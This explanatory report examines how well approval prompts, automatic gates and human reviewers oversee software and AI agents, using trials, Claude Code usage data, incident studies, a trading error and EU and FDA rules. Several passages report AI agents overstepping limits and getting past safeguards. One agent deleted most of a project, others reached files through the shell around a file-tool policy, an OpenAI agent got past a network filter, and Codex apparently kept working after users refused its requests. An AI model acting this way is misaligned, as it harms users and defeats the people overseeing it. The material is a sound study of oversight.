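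The software contained no AI, but the block worked like the fixed gates on AI agents. It checked only whether both drugs were on order and couldn't account for the patient's situation. The condition was a good one, since Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that clearly matter. But about 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, in some cases for good reasons, such as treatment for HIV. So a fixed gate based on sound expert knowledge can still make false blocks that matter.

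The trial also shows that a block can cause harm even when people can override it. The prescribers could have certified that their patients needed both drugs. An AI agent that meets a block might give up, try another route or hand the case to an employee, so the rate of delays in this trial doesn't predict how often a block would harm an agent's users. But a company with this kind of gate could check, as in the trial, what happened to the people whose requests the gate refused.

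Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) also tested a milder alert, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, on prescribers who ordered warfarin together with certain common painkillers. The new alert made them respond before they could continue, while the ordinary one only displayed a warning. The new alert had no clear effect on prescribing. The inconvenient block in the team's other trial did change behaviour, but it also delayed some treatment.

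Most alerts do less harm than the nearly hard stop did. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and reports that almost all found better prescribing. It mentions two exceptions: the four delayed treatments, and a hospital where infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner.

After the trial, the two hospitals had a pharmacist call the prescriber whenever someone ordered both drugs. Unlike the block, the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs them, but this kind of intervention seldom changed an order in the control group (13.5%).

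### When people check an AI's judgment

In the experiments so far, people decided whether an action could go ahead. Many reviewers instead check an AI's opinion on a case, such as a diagnosis or a grade, and have to correct it if it is wrong. They need to form their own view of the case, which the AI's opinion can influence.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

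| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases. The effect may be larger or smaller in a real clinic, where readers know their software and its errors may be rarer or more obvious.

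A more recent experiment separates the effect of a wrong suggestion from the effect of being told that an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in June 2026, education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. The work and the score were the same for everyone, but some experts read that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. The researchers then measured how far each expert's corrected mark still was from the objective one.

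When scores were too harsh, the error remaining after expert review was 22% larger if the scores were labeled as AI-generated. Suppose a student deserves 70 points but receives 50. If experts raised the score to 60 when they thought a colleague had marked the work, leaving an error of 10 points, a 22% larger error would leave the student with about 58. When scores were too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

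People therefore don't defer to everything an AI produces. The researchers' analysis suggests that the experts saw a harsh AI as more capable and more responsible for the mark, and that this explains over half of the difference. This analysis is less reliable than the main comparison because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the experts' opinions of the AI. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers says people in education tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

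The experts made their weakest corrections when an AI had marked too harshly. This matters for schools because students are unlikely to complain about a lenient mark but depend on the reviewing teacher to correct a harsh one.

Reviewers can also fail to correct a fault that no single case reveals. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, had personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some used an AI designed to be fair and others used one that discriminated, and both groups followed the advice equally often. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but the reviewers did not prevent discrimination by the discriminatory one.

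This would be expected if discrimination shows up mainly as a pattern across many applicants. A banker who reads one file at a time has the same limit as the reviewer of the calendar assistant, because he can't see what the AI would have recommended for an otherwise identical applicant. But in interviews from the same project, many of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests another cause as well.

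People can also rely on an AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put less effort into their own checking when the AI was confident. A reviewer may therefore do less work on a case and still overrule a correct prediction.

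In an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a human in the loop*) let some participants adjust an algorithm's prediction, while others could only accept it unchanged. Being able to adjust the prediction made people more willing to use the algorithm but made their decisions less accurate.

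## Records from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems cover people doing their own work, with their own files or money at stake. But the companies that keep these records usually don't know which actions a reviewer should have stopped, as researchers do in an experiment.

### What users approve

Anthropic published data from everyday use of Claude Code alongside its experiment with 1,053 testers. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

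A careful user would approve 99% of prompts if 99 out of 100 were for harmless commands, so a 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own that people have stopped reading. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is so high that many users must be clicking through by reflex. That is plausible, mainly because the testers in the experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%, but the company doesn't say whether it measured both figures the same way, so they don't establish a trend.

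A rejected plan isn't necessarily a dangerous one, since a user may reject it because she prefers another approach or forgot to mention something. Still, users clearly don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. Perhaps they read plans because they have opinions about how the work should go, while few people have an opinion about a single command.

Many users have also told the software to stop asking for permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start any program on the computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to someone else. If both percentages are of all active users,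 as Anthropic's wording suggests, almost everyone who had written a rule had allowed nearly anything.

The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all the prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### How users loosen a gate

People can often change the rule of a fixed gate that interrupts them. Suppose a programmer's agent runs her tests forty times a day, and the gate requires her approval each time. She could allow one exact command, but that rule wouldn't cover tests of other files. So she allows every command that begins with "python". The gate now allows her tests without a prompt, along with any other Python program the agent writes.

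An approval prompt may offer the user a broad rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's programming agent Codex, which the user had asked to replace one word in one file. Codex proposed a script of several commands, and one option was to approve it and never be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who chooses that option also won't be asked before later "sed -i" edits to other files.

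Each needless prompt interrupts the programmer immediately, while the harm from a rule that is too broad may come months later or never. She therefore has a steady reason to loosen the gate and hardly any reason to tighten it again. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user of an agent has to do her own work and supervise the software at the same time. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, but the conflict between these two jobs is easy to see in the figures for Claude Code.

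Strict rules can lead to the same result. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Auto mode, Anthropic's learned gate, suspends the broadest of these rules until the user switches to another mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend will never be complete.

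### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

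Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the software flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. They therefore don't show that auto mode prevented the harm. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes, and the software flags every session that contains it.

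| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The software might flag harmless sessions more often in auto mode if, for example, it reacts to dangerous commands that the classifier has already blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

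Users also chose their own mode. Developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake there would do more damage. Serious harm would then be more common in their sessions whichever gate they used. If people instead chose auto mode for long and ambitious tasks, which have more chances to go wrong, serious harm would be more common in auto mode sessions.

The grading may also favour auto mode. When the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The grading model had to make almost the same judgement, whether the user had asked for the action. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will fail to count some of the harm that the classifier let through.

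Finally, even in a session with manual approval, some actions can run without a person seeing them. About half of the command-line users had standing rules that let commands run without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions a user had read and approved, so some of the 6.3% may have come from users loosening a fixed gate with these rules rather than from careless review.

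Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and grading a random sample of all their sessions. The sample would need to be large, because serious harm is presumably rare outside the flagged sessions.

### The learned gate's errors on real actions

The experiment with testers left out false blocks. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, and reported that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless commands would have fewer than one false block on average. Anthropic built the gate, and its employees may work in ways the gate handles unusually well, so outside users could see more false blocks.

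The same test included 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In a typical miss, a user had told the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for the agent to overwrite the code's history on the shared server.

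Anthropic found these 52 actions because an employee refused them or somebody flagged them afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed can't be in the set, and they may be harder for a classifier to catch too. The set also can't show whether people do better than the classifier, because people's refusals helped select the cases.

In the earlier article, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. By August 2026, it claimed that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. The later claim is about typical users, so the earlier one may still hold for someone who reads each command.

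Counts of blocks are even harder to interpret. The payroll company Gusto uses auto mode, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a block. That figure would be the same if every blocked command had been harmless, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the gate is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

### 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

Zhong and colleagues instead collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from issue pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

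The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work. One report can have several causes, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model made a mistake, ignored an instruction or followed an attacker's | 168 | 58% |
| The software around the model failed to prevent the harm | 218 | 75% |
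| – including fixed policies that didn't suit the task | 130 | 45% |
| The user's review failed | 105 | 36% |
| – including automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| – including approval of a prompt that didn't show what would happen | 31 | 11% |

In most cases of automatic approval, the user had switched off the prompts. In the 31 cases with an uninformative prompt, a user could have read it carefully and still not known what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup program looks routine, but the prompt shows only the program's name, not its code.

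The gates often checked the wrong thing. In 77 reports, a policy covered the agent's built-in file tools but not shell commands, so the agent could reach the same files through the shell, a failure of complete mediation. In 52 reports, which may overlap with those 77, a filter judged a command by its text when the text didn't reveal its effect. Failures of this kind also happen at AI companies. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter, and the company paused work on its most capable models.

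Zhong and colleagues conclude that policies fixed in advance don't suit agents, because nobody can predict which files a task will need. Their examples support part of this. Some products let agents change anything in a project, including files that hold passwords, while strict isolation in others blocked ordinary tests and led users to turn it off. But users don't file complaints when a gate blocks a harmful deletion, so the reports can show how fixed policies fail, but not how often they fail or whether a different kind of gate would fail less.

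Complaints have other gaps. Without the number of sessions, we can't use the 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor to judge which product is safer. People also can't complain about harm they haven't noticed. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of affected users had noticed at once and 10% later, while 8% still didn't know. Those 8% are in the data only because security researchers described the attacks, most of which involved secretly copied passwords or keys. In ordinary use, people may never discover such leaks.

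Even a detailed complaint can't establish that review would have prevented the damage. A user who had switched off the prompts might, if prompted, have approved the command that caused the damage. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that no one had yet shown to cause harm when it was found. The table of causes gives these reports the same weight as reports of actual damage, such as a lost hard drive.

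Zhong and colleagues also built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, much as an edit automaton does. The user reviews what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. Once an agent has read a password, holding back changes can't undo that, so YoloFS still has to ask the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

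### What developers report about themselves

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports how software practitioners say they handle permission prompts. It draws on interviews with 18 people between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
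| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more carefully | 76.6% |
| I refuse blanket permission and want a prompt each time | 22.4% |

A 97% approval rate could reflect a lot of sensible behaviour if people save their attention for the riskier requests, approving harmless commands and stopping at dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers did not review commands this way, though their own work wasn't at stake.

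People probably overstate how careful they are, though. Of the survey's 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to answer in their own words, described partial understanding or none. This contrast is only suggestive because the survey and interviews covered different groups. Nobody compared the answers with logs of what the same people had approved, which would show how careful they were.

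The researchers recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. People with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to respond. Like the public complaints, the sample could easily miss people who never think about prompts.

The interviews are more useful for understanding why people approve actions. One developer described having three hours to deliver some work, reading none of the agent's output and testing only whether the result ran. Because people may approve actions out of hurry or habit, the researchers warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference. A gate that learned from such approvals would learn to allow actions that people had approved without much thought.

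A refusal can also be ambiguous, because a user who blocks a command may object only to that command or to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

### A trading error at Citigroup

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published a *Final Notice* (2024) on an order placed in May 2022. Together, the notices give a nearly complete account of what each check on the order did. No AI model was involved. A trader at Citigroup's London unit made a typing error, and the order was then subject to fixed blocks, warnings the trader could override, and monitoring by people watching the market.

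On 2 May, the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars. The order screen accepted either an amount of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth more than 7,600 dollars. This created 349 orders, one for each stock, worth 444 billion dollars in total.

One field on the screen multiplied the units by the index price, which should have revealed the mistake. But the price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

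The software then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings included both hard and soft blocks, and a trader can override only the soft ones. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. A last window showed the value of the remaining orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

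| Step | Orders | Value in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | 444 |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | 248 |
| The trading system rejects some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | 7 |
| The rest reaches the trading algorithm | 284 | 189 |
| Automatic checks suspend orders during trading | 242 | 163 |
| Orders that no check suspends | 42 | 24.6 |

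The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. When the trader cancelled the basket, about 14 minutes after trading began, the algorithm had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars, 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen more than 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost 48 million dollars. The FCA states in its press release that the bank's controls blocked 255 billion dollars, including the seven rejected orders.

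The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket's value, and the soft blocks stopped nothing. One soft block, which applied to any basket above 100 million dollars, did detect the problem. Its message, near the bottom of the list, was that the total was unavailable because of the missing market data. If that check had been a hard block, none of the shares would have been sold. As in Yan's experiment, a person could approve what the gate had flagged, and here that person was the one who had made the mistake.

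The hard blocks also had a serious gap, because their limit of 2 billion dollars applied to each order separately. A basket of 349 orders could therefore reach almost 700 billion dollars without triggering them. The refund gate that allows ten refunds of 499 dollars has the same gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. London also had a hard block on orders that were very large compared with a stock's normal daily trading, but it covered only orders that went to the market by a different route. The FCA found that either of these two blocks would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied.

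The people assigned to watch for trouble didn't stop it either. The usual team was on leave, and the colleague covering for it didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader found the mistake after noticing that the bank's risk figures looked wrong, and cancelled the basket 20 minutes before the second team sent its first email about the problem.

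The regulators also found signs that the bank had loosened its controls, as Claude Code's users do. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the limit on price movement, above which an order would be suspended, from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the limit again until after the error, when the bank put it back to 5%. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. According to the PRA, the bank's auditors had already reported that year that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

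In a separate system for price quotes, traders changed a limit about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. They didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of these changes raised the limit, so most weren't attempts to trade in larger amounts. But a bank can't know which limits are in force if it doesn't control who changes them.

The two British regulators fined the bank a total of about 62 million pounds. The German regulator BaFin (2024) fined Citigroup's European unit almost 13 million euros for ineffective trading limits and controls.

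Like the GPT-4o rollback, the case became public because something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often traders were right to heed a soft warning or to override one. A hard block at 100 million dollars would have prevented the error, but it might also have stopped many legitimate baskets. Eleven days later, Citigroup introduced a limit of 4 billion dollars in London. A mistaken basket worth 3 billion dollars would still pass, and the bank would again depend on the trader to read the warnings.

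## What regulators accept from a gate and require from a person

The regulators that fined Citigroup judged its controls after an error got past them. Other rules apply before anything goes wrong and specify which checks a company may rely on and where it needs a person. A law's wording is good evidence of what companies must do, but it can't show whether compliance prevents harm.

### Updates approved in advance

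In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains an AI model every few months might have to apply each time. To avoid this, the company can describe its future updates in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those updates without applying again.

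The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes, each with the performance it should reach, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. The company also has to explain whether software or a person will install the updates, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.

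The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are the results an update must achieve before release. The developers may not use the test data to build the update, and the company must compare the update with both the original device and the latest version. If an update misses the criteria, the company records the failure and doesn't release it.

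The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The combined effect needs attention because changes that look beneficial separately can work badly together, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

The protocol is an update gate that the regulator approves and the company operates. The FDA doesn't intend to re-review updates that a company makes under its plan. But if the company departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application, so the company can't loosen this gate as easily as a programmer can loosen the rules in Claude Code.

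The protocol leaves some room for judgment after a failed test. The company may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if a server crashed, but each repeat gives a weak update another chance to pass by luck.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, hospital software reads signals such as heart activity and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The update must lower the false-alarm rate significantly, while its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

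The FDA gives letters instead of numbers for these limits. Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points and d is the update's sensitivity minus the original's. The update passes this part of the test if

lower end of the 95% confidence interval for d > −3 points.

The table shows two possible tests of such an update, with invented results. In both, the false-alarm rate has fallen clearly.

| | Test with 1,000 emergencies | Test with 200 emergencies |
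|---|---|---|
| Detected only by the original | 30 | 6 |
| Detected only by the update | 22 | 4 |
| Change in sensitivity | −0.8 points | −1.0 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.2 to +0.6 points | −4.1 to +2.1 points |
| Verdict | Release | Do not release |

The measured loss is almost the same, but 200 emergencies are too few to rule out a loss of more than 3 points, so the uncertainty counts against the update. A gate that blocked only statistically significant losses would have released the update after either test.

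Comparing each update with the original device prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to stay within 3 points of the version before it, ten updates that each lost 1 point could all pass and leave the device 10 points worse. Something similar happened in one of Nakajima's runs.

In the FDA's contrasting case, the retrained model detects emergencies as well as before, and the company notices that the model can also predict them before they begin. To advertise this, the company needs a new submission, because the plan included neither the new claim nor a method for testing it. Early warnings might help patients more than fewer false alarms would, but the company can't release them under the plan.

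A change on the list can still fall outside the plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to establish the correct answers for the test by a different method from the one in the protocol. The company needs to make a new submission even if the new method is just as good.

These examples come from the December 2024 edition. The FDA's August 2025 edition has the same three parts. It also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

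### Use of the plans, and models that never change

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after release. That total doesn't show how many of those devices have a change control plan. Most models on the market stay fixed after authorisation.

One company has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the requirements. The update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears), and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to confirm that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, a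 check that would have caught the drop in Spanish in the shop's invented update.

A fixed model may need checking too, because its accuracy can fall when patients or scanners change. An update gate can't detect this, since there is no update to test. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture such a gradual decline either, because it is not a reportable event. In its guidance, the FDA asks companies about their plans for monitoring devices in use and lists a shift in the data as a possible reason to retrain.

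### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company sells a high-risk AI system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the company had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

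This resembles the American plan, but it is much less specific. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't define how detailed the description must be. The term "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's law on medical devices, which applies to the same products. A company may therefore plan changes, but it can't be sure that "we will retrain the model on new scans" is precise enough. The FDA, by contrast, would expect the plan to include the test and the required result.

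A proposed reform of EU medical device law would also introduce change control plans. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't change. But the plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't. For example, the company discovered the patient monitor's early warnings by accident.

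### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person assigned to oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
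- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every case, so human-on-the-loop monitoring can be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

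These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

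Article 14 lists five abilities that overseers must be given, but it doesn't require them to achieve any particular result. The patient monitor must detect a certain share of emergencies, but no article specifies what share of the system's errors an overseer must catch. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they approved most of them. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less frequent or less severe. They distinguish three levels: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and, most demanding, working with the system to do better than either would alone. A company could give its overseers all five abilities without finding out whether they achieve any of these levels.

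### When a human step doesn't count

European data protection law has dealt with nominal reviewers for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. That would include refusing a loan, but probably not refusing to refund an espresso machine.

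The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm" on every decision. A person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they should consider all the relevant data.

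In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a score that one company calculated and another used to make a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that its customers made the decisions.

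The Court ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

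The same reasoning could apply to a learned gate that returns "ask". If a bank's model flags applications and an employee refuses nearly every flagged one because of the flag, the employee's involvement may not take the decision outside Article 22. The Court settled which step can count as the decision, but not how much review is enough. It set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and it didn't examine how carefully any bank's staff review applications.

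### Reviewers who could not refuse

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, has collected cases of nominal review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) expressly offers no legal interpretation, but it explains why people with formal power might not use it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated notices claiming that people had been overpaid benefits. Many didn't review them properly, partly because staff targets were based on the number of notices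 rather than their accuracy.

The EDPS recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. It is hard to establish how heavily staff rely on a system. An audit of VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the approval rate for Claude Code, this figure alone doesn't show that people had stopped thinking. An auditor also needs to know what officers did when VioGén was wrong.

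### Green's objection

Green (2022) argues that badly run reviews are only part of the problem. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials remain free to override the software, or that their involvement be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly can't.

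He also argues that such policies do harm. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, so nobody has to fix the algorithm or ask whether the agency should use one at all. When something goes wrong, the official can take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching.

Green proposes overseeing the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For example, an agency that wanted officials to check an algorithm's benefit decisions would first have to test whether officials catch the wrong ones.

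Green's survey shows what the policies demand, but he didn't test reviewers working under them, so the claim that people can't do the job depends on experiments in other settings. The experiments with permission prompts and mammograms support it, but Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers' results depend a lot on what the screen shows them. Green's proposal doesn't assume that nobody can do the job, since an agency with a good form of review could present evidence that it works.

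### Hearing an objection

Defenders of human review can argue that reviewers do more than catch errors. Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan can explain her situation to a reviewer, who can make an exception that no rule provides for and must give reasons for the decision. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision serve this purpose.

Green's evidence is much weaker against this kind of review. A person who hears an appeal doesn't have to find a rare error in a long series of routine cases, because the applicant has already identified the case. The applicant also usually brings information that the software lacked, as the customer with the leaking espresso machine could. The reviewer has more time, too. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and can pay for 100 hours of review, officials have 36 seconds per case when they check every decision, but an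 hour per case when they hear only the 1% of people who appeal.

Appeals come after the decision, and they depend on people knowing that something is wrong and having the time and confidence to complain. If a lender's model discriminates against an applicant, she sees only her own refusal and may not know why it happened. An agency that relies on appeals would still need tests and audits to find the errors that nobody reports.

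The person who hears the appeal must also be able to change the outcome. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but, according to the EDPS, had no power to change how it used the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An official can sign for 500 cases a day, but it would make more sense to hold the people who chose the software and set the official's workload responsible for most of the errors.

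### Conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions for human oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the task. The Polish advisers had a way to intervene but often lacked the freedom to use it. Robodebt's staff had targets that conflicted with the task. The AI Act covers the first two conditions in some detail and requires overseers to have authority, but a legal requirement can't easily stop a manager from discouraging overrides.

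Some of the EDPS's practical suggestions are meant to keep the reviewer's judgment independent. Reviewers can record their own opinion before they see the system's output, or two people can assess a case without knowing each other's answer. Reviewing only a sample of decisions saves time, but the reviewer sees errors after they have taken effect, and the review doesn't protect people whose cases aren't in the sample.

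Another suggestion comes from airport security, where software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener whether he caught it. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare. It also measures their performance, as the dangerous commands did in Anthropic's experiment. If a screener catches 45 of 50 planted threats, his true rate for threats of that kind is probably between about 79% and 96%.

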